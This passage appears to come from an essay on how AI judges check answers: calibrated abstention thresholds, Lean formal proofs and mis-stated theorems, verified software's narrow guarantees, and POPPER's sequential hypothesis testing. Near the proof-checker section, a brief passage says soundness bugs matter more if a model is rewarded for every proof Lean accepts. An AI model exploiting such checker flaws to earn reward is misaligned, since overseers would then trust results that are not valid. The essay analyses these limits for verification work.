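To apply the rule, a developer needs to know how likely the judge is to be wrong about a particular answer, and its average accuracy doesn't show that. Inconsistent verdicts are one sign of uncertainty. Badshah and colleagues' *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* measures uncertainty as the entropy of the probabilities the judge gives to "True" and "False" just before it states its verdict. The entropy is 0.06 for a 99–1 split and 0.67 for a 60–40 split.

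The system needs two entropy thresholds, one for verdicts from memory and one for verdicts after a search. The developer sets them in advance:

1. Collect answers already known to be right or wrong. Each calibration in the experiments used 1,000.
2. Have the judge grade every answer twice, from memory and with three web search results, and record its entropy each time.
3. For each possible pair of thresholds, count how many verdicts the system would accept and how many of those would be wrong.
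4. Calculate an upper limit on the true error rate, at 95% confidence.
5. Choose the pair that accepts the most verdicts while keeping this limit below a target, such as 10%.

The upper limit allows for luck in a small sample. It is 10.2% if 5 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, but about 6.3% if 50 of 1,000 are wrong.

For a new answer, the system accepts the verdict from memory if the verdict's entropy is below the first threshold. Otherwise, it searches and applies the second threshold. It marks answers that fail both for human review.

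The table shows the percentage of answers on which one judge, Qwen3-14B, gave a verdict. In each cell, the first number is for answers from the small Qwen3-8B and the second is for those from the larger Llama 3.1 70B.

| Question set | Memory only, 20% error target | With search, 20% error target | With search, 10% error target |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 87 / 84 | 100 / 100 | 78 / 46 |
| Natural Questions | 14 / 12 | 81 / 51 | 5 / 5 |
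| PopQA | 15 / 15 | 100 / 77 | 89 / 4 |
| HotpotQA | 35 / 24 | 86 / 53 | 26 / 7 |

Search let the system grade far more answers, but a 20% error target allows one accepted verdict in five to be wrong. With a 10% target, the judge could grade fewer than half of the stronger model's answers on any question set. With a 5% target, it graded 12% of that model's TriviaQA answers and almost none of its answers on the other sets. The method therefore shows a weak judge's limits, but it leaves people many answers to grade.

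Average error rates stayed at or below the target in all 32 combinations of judge, answering model and question set. With Qwen3-8B as both judge and answering model, for example, the error rate at the 20% target was 16% on TriviaQA and 18% on HotpotQA. These averages are a weaker result than the guarantee that at least 95% of calibrations will keep the true error rate below the target.

The guarantee holds only if the calibration answers come from the same source as the answers the system will later grade, and if their labels are right. In the main experiments, a small model produced the labels by comparing answers with references. The proof also assumes a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the system picks the best of many pairs, so the chosen pair is more likely to have done well by chance. Badshah and colleagues offer a stricter version that corrects for this.

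Even when the conditions hold, the limit applies to accepted verdicts as a group, with wrong acceptances and wrong rejections counted together. The share of wrong answers that the judge accepts could therefore be much higher than the target. A model's answers also keep changing during training, so a developer who used this judge for rewards would have to keep recalibrating it.

Search results also change over time. When the researchers repeated their searches about three months later on two question sets, fewer than half of all the distinct pages found appeared in both the old and new results. Error rates stayed below the targets, and the share of answers graded changed by at most six percentage points. The search engine seems to have found different pages of similar quality.

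The system doesn't save as many searches as it could. At the 20% target on TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B could grade more than 80% of the answers from memory alone, but the combined system accepted only about 45% without searching. This happens because the system chooses thresholds to grade as many answers as possible, regardless of how many searches that takes. A developer who wanted fewer searches could choose the pair of thresholds that needed the fewest while still grading enough answers.

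### From test runs to proofs

Running a program shows only what it does on the inputs tested. The earlier faulty program, `sum(range(1, n))`, gives the right answer for n = 0, so a judge that tried only that case would accept it. Rare faults are hard to find by testing. If a program fails on 1 in 10,000 inputs, 1,000 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time.

A formal proof can cover every input. In Lean, an author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and Lean checks that each step is valid. The judge doesn't have to understand the proof, but someone must still confirm that the formal theorem is the one people wanted proved.

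Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example of a false statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The statement is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. It is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written but would reject any attempted proof.

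A mistake that makes a statement too weak is more dangerous, because the weak statement may still have a valid proof. Suppose someone proves that the summing program never returns a negative number. The proof is correct and covers every n, but it doesn't show that the program returns the right sum.

For some theorems, even reading the formal statement takes a lot of work. The Xena post describes a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, and the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

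The author thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for many errors, since a wrongly defined group would probably make the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove. The proof is weaker evidence against errors that make the theorem easier to prove.

A model could check whether the formal statement matches the informal one, but that judgment could also be wrong. In the *ProofPatch* test, a model judge assessed such matches correctly only about 84% of the time, and evidence from Lean didn't help.

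### The October 2026 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with results on 372 problems. About 45% came with some Lean code. The next day, it withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated the argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on.

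Xena confirms that none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had Lean code. This is weak evidence that the code kept errors out of the other manuscripts, because all three withdrawals came from one mistake, and a single mistake placed at random would have had a 55% chance of landing in a manuscript without code. The way Lean works is a better reason to expect it to catch such a mistake. If someone had tried to formalize the faulty argument, Lean would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

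*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to some of the manuscripts OpenAI released, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results" (those without formal proofs) "could have issues".

A manuscript can come with Lean code that doesn't prove its main result. Xena counts 290 theorems with code and finds that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the main theorem. One manuscript claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the manuscript's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. In these cases, a judge that accepted any manuscript with working Lean code would still be relying on the informal argument for the main theorem.

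Checking a formal proof can also take a lot of computing power. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) announced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem. Claude wrote the proof's 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, working largely by itself. The Xena post describes an attempt to check it on a computer that ran out of memory, after which Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

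A formal proof takes a lot of work for one verdict, but people also needed months to verify Andrew Wiles's original 129-page proof. A formal proof has to be written only once, and anyone with a large enough computer can recheck it. It makes most sense for results that many others will build on, because one hidden error could spoil a lot of later work.

Proof checkers can have bugs too. Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let a checker accept an invalid proof. Such flaws matter more when a model can be rewarded for exploiting them, for example if a developer rewards it for every proof that Lean accepts.

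### What a proof about software covers

Formal proofs of software used to take experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. It also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

Fuzz tests are small programs that feed a library many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes, but they check only the inputs they try. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these programs would exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, which is more inputs than testing could ever cover.

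The guarantee is still narrow. It covers only the parts of each library that the test programs use, and it does not establish that the output is right. An image library that turned every picture upside down could satisfy it. The guarantee also applies to a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, so it might not hold on a real machine that differs from the model.

The proofs cover compiled code, the instructions that the processor runs, so they don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs. But they don't automatically carry over to versions of the same libraries compiled for other processors. Most desktop computers and servers use x86 processors, which are harder to model than RISC-V. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof that covers a whole x86 program running on Linux, which the companies behind it believe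 is the first of its kind.

As models make proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to prove. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues this using the example of an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude translate a software toolkit into formal code. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of fixes for bugs and timing errors. Tolmach and Klaus agree that this is an excellent way to find bugs, but they point out that it doesn't show the toolkit is correct, because a proof verifies only the model and specification that someone wrote down. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the library proofs support it.

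This suggests dividing the work between the judge and a proof checker. A person who can't follow 10,000 lines of code may be able to decide whether "never crashes on inputs under 64 megabytes" is the property they need. If it is, the proof checker can check the proof that the code has it.

### Testing a hypothesis with data

A judge needs data to find out whether a gene regulates the production of a protein, because a proof can't show it. Data are noisy, so a false hypothesis will sometimes pass a test by luck, and the risk grows if the judge keeps running tests until one succeeds. With a 10% false positive rate per test, a false hypothesis has a 27% chance of passing at least one of three independent tests and a 41% chance of passing at least one of five.

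Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, designed a system called POPPER to prevent this. It starts from the null hypothesis, the assumption that the claimed effect doesn't exist, and looks for evidence against it:

1. A model proposes a test whose result should show no effect if the null hypothesis is true. It sees the names of the available data tables and columns but not the data.
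2. A second model rates how strongly the test bears on the hypothesis, and the system discards weak tests.
3. An agent writes and runs code to carry out the test. This gives a p-value, p, the chance of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value, which is 1/(2√p) in their published example, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests.
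5. If the product reaches 1/α, where α is the acceptable false positive rate, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a fixed limit.

With α at 10%, the product of the e-values has to reach 10. This product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1. If there is no real effect, each test is a bet at fair odds or worse, so the gambler has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching $10, whichever bets they choose and whenever they stop. The system can therefore decide after each result whether to run another test, and the false positive rate will still be at most 10%.

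In one example, POPPER tested whether the gene ZAP70 regulates production of interleukin-2, an immune protein. The first test found nothing (p = 1) and reduced the total to 0.5. The second, with p = 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The third produced no result, which seems to have halved the total. The fourth had p = 0.00047 and raised it to 30.78, well past 10.

The second test shows why the choice of tests matters. It checked whether ZAP70 and genes related to interleukin-2 are active in the same tissues. Immune cells called T cells use both, so tissues with many T cells could show this pattern even if ZAP70 regulated nothing. Without this test, the total would have been about 5.8, and POPPER would have needed more evidence.

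The table compares POPPER with three alternatives. The researchers created false hypotheses by shuffling the data to remove any real relationships. Each cell gives the percentages of false and true hypotheses accepted, in that order.

| Method | Published findings from six fields | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10.3 / 63.8 | 8.2 / 58.0 | 8.5 / 59.1 |
| POPPER without the relevance check | 13.4 / 61.0 | 34.0 / 89.7 | 30.0 / 71.7 |
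| POPPER combining p-values by an older method | 31.1 / 74.1 | 26.4 / 80.0 | 17.3 / 65.0 |
| A general-purpose agent that writes code | 7.8 / 38.3 | 0.0 / 1.0 | 0.0 / 2.0 |

POPPER kept false positives near 10% while accepting around 60% of the true hypotheses. The general-purpose agent had even fewer false positives, but on the gene questions it accepted almost no hypotheses. Each set of gene hypotheses contained only 20 true ones, so the percentages are rough. On the interleukin-2 task, nine specialists did about as well as POPPER but took almost ten times as long.

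The mathematics controls false positives only if the models meet its conditions. Most of these results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku and the same formula, POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses. Human reviewers judged 77% of 90 proposed tests relevant enough to the hypothesis, while the model checking relevance passed 85%.

The proof also assumes that the models' training was independent of the data. That is doubtful here because the data are public, and a model may have been trained on papers that use them. It could then choose tests that succeeded in those papers. Shuffling the data would hide this problem because the papers' results no longer hold in shuffled tables.

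POPPER's "experiments" in these trials only analyzed existing data. A laboratory test would provide evidence that no model could have seen in training, but it might take weeks and cost far more than running code. POPPER also failed to accept about 40% of the true hypotheses, so a judge shouldn't treat "not accepted" as "false".

### When no check can settle the question in time

Suppose a model proposes a flood defense plan to protect a city until 2060. A judge can look up rainfall records, rerun the engineering calculations and confirm the budget, but the city has to decide now, before the judge can observe whether the defenses hold until 2060. The city could build the first stage and compare the plan's early predictions with what happens, but a plan that correctly predicts the next five years can still be wrong about the next thirty.

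Lookups and proofs can inform a value judgment but cannot settle it. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and must choose between the patient who would gain the most years of life and the one who has waited longest. Medical records can supply the survival estimates and waiting times, and a proof could show that a choice follows from the hospital's rules, but neither can determine how much a year of life should count against a year of waiting. A survey could show what the public thinks, but whether the hospital should follow the majority is another value judgment.

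Withholding a verdict when uncertain is also harder in these cases. Badshah and colleagues leave subjective questions to future work, and their method has no obvious way to handle them because it sets its thresholds using answers already known to be right or wrong. Nobody will know which answer was right about the flood plan until 2060, and people may never agree on the right answer in the kidney case. A judge can still report its confidence, but a developer can't test how often it is wrong at a given confidence level.
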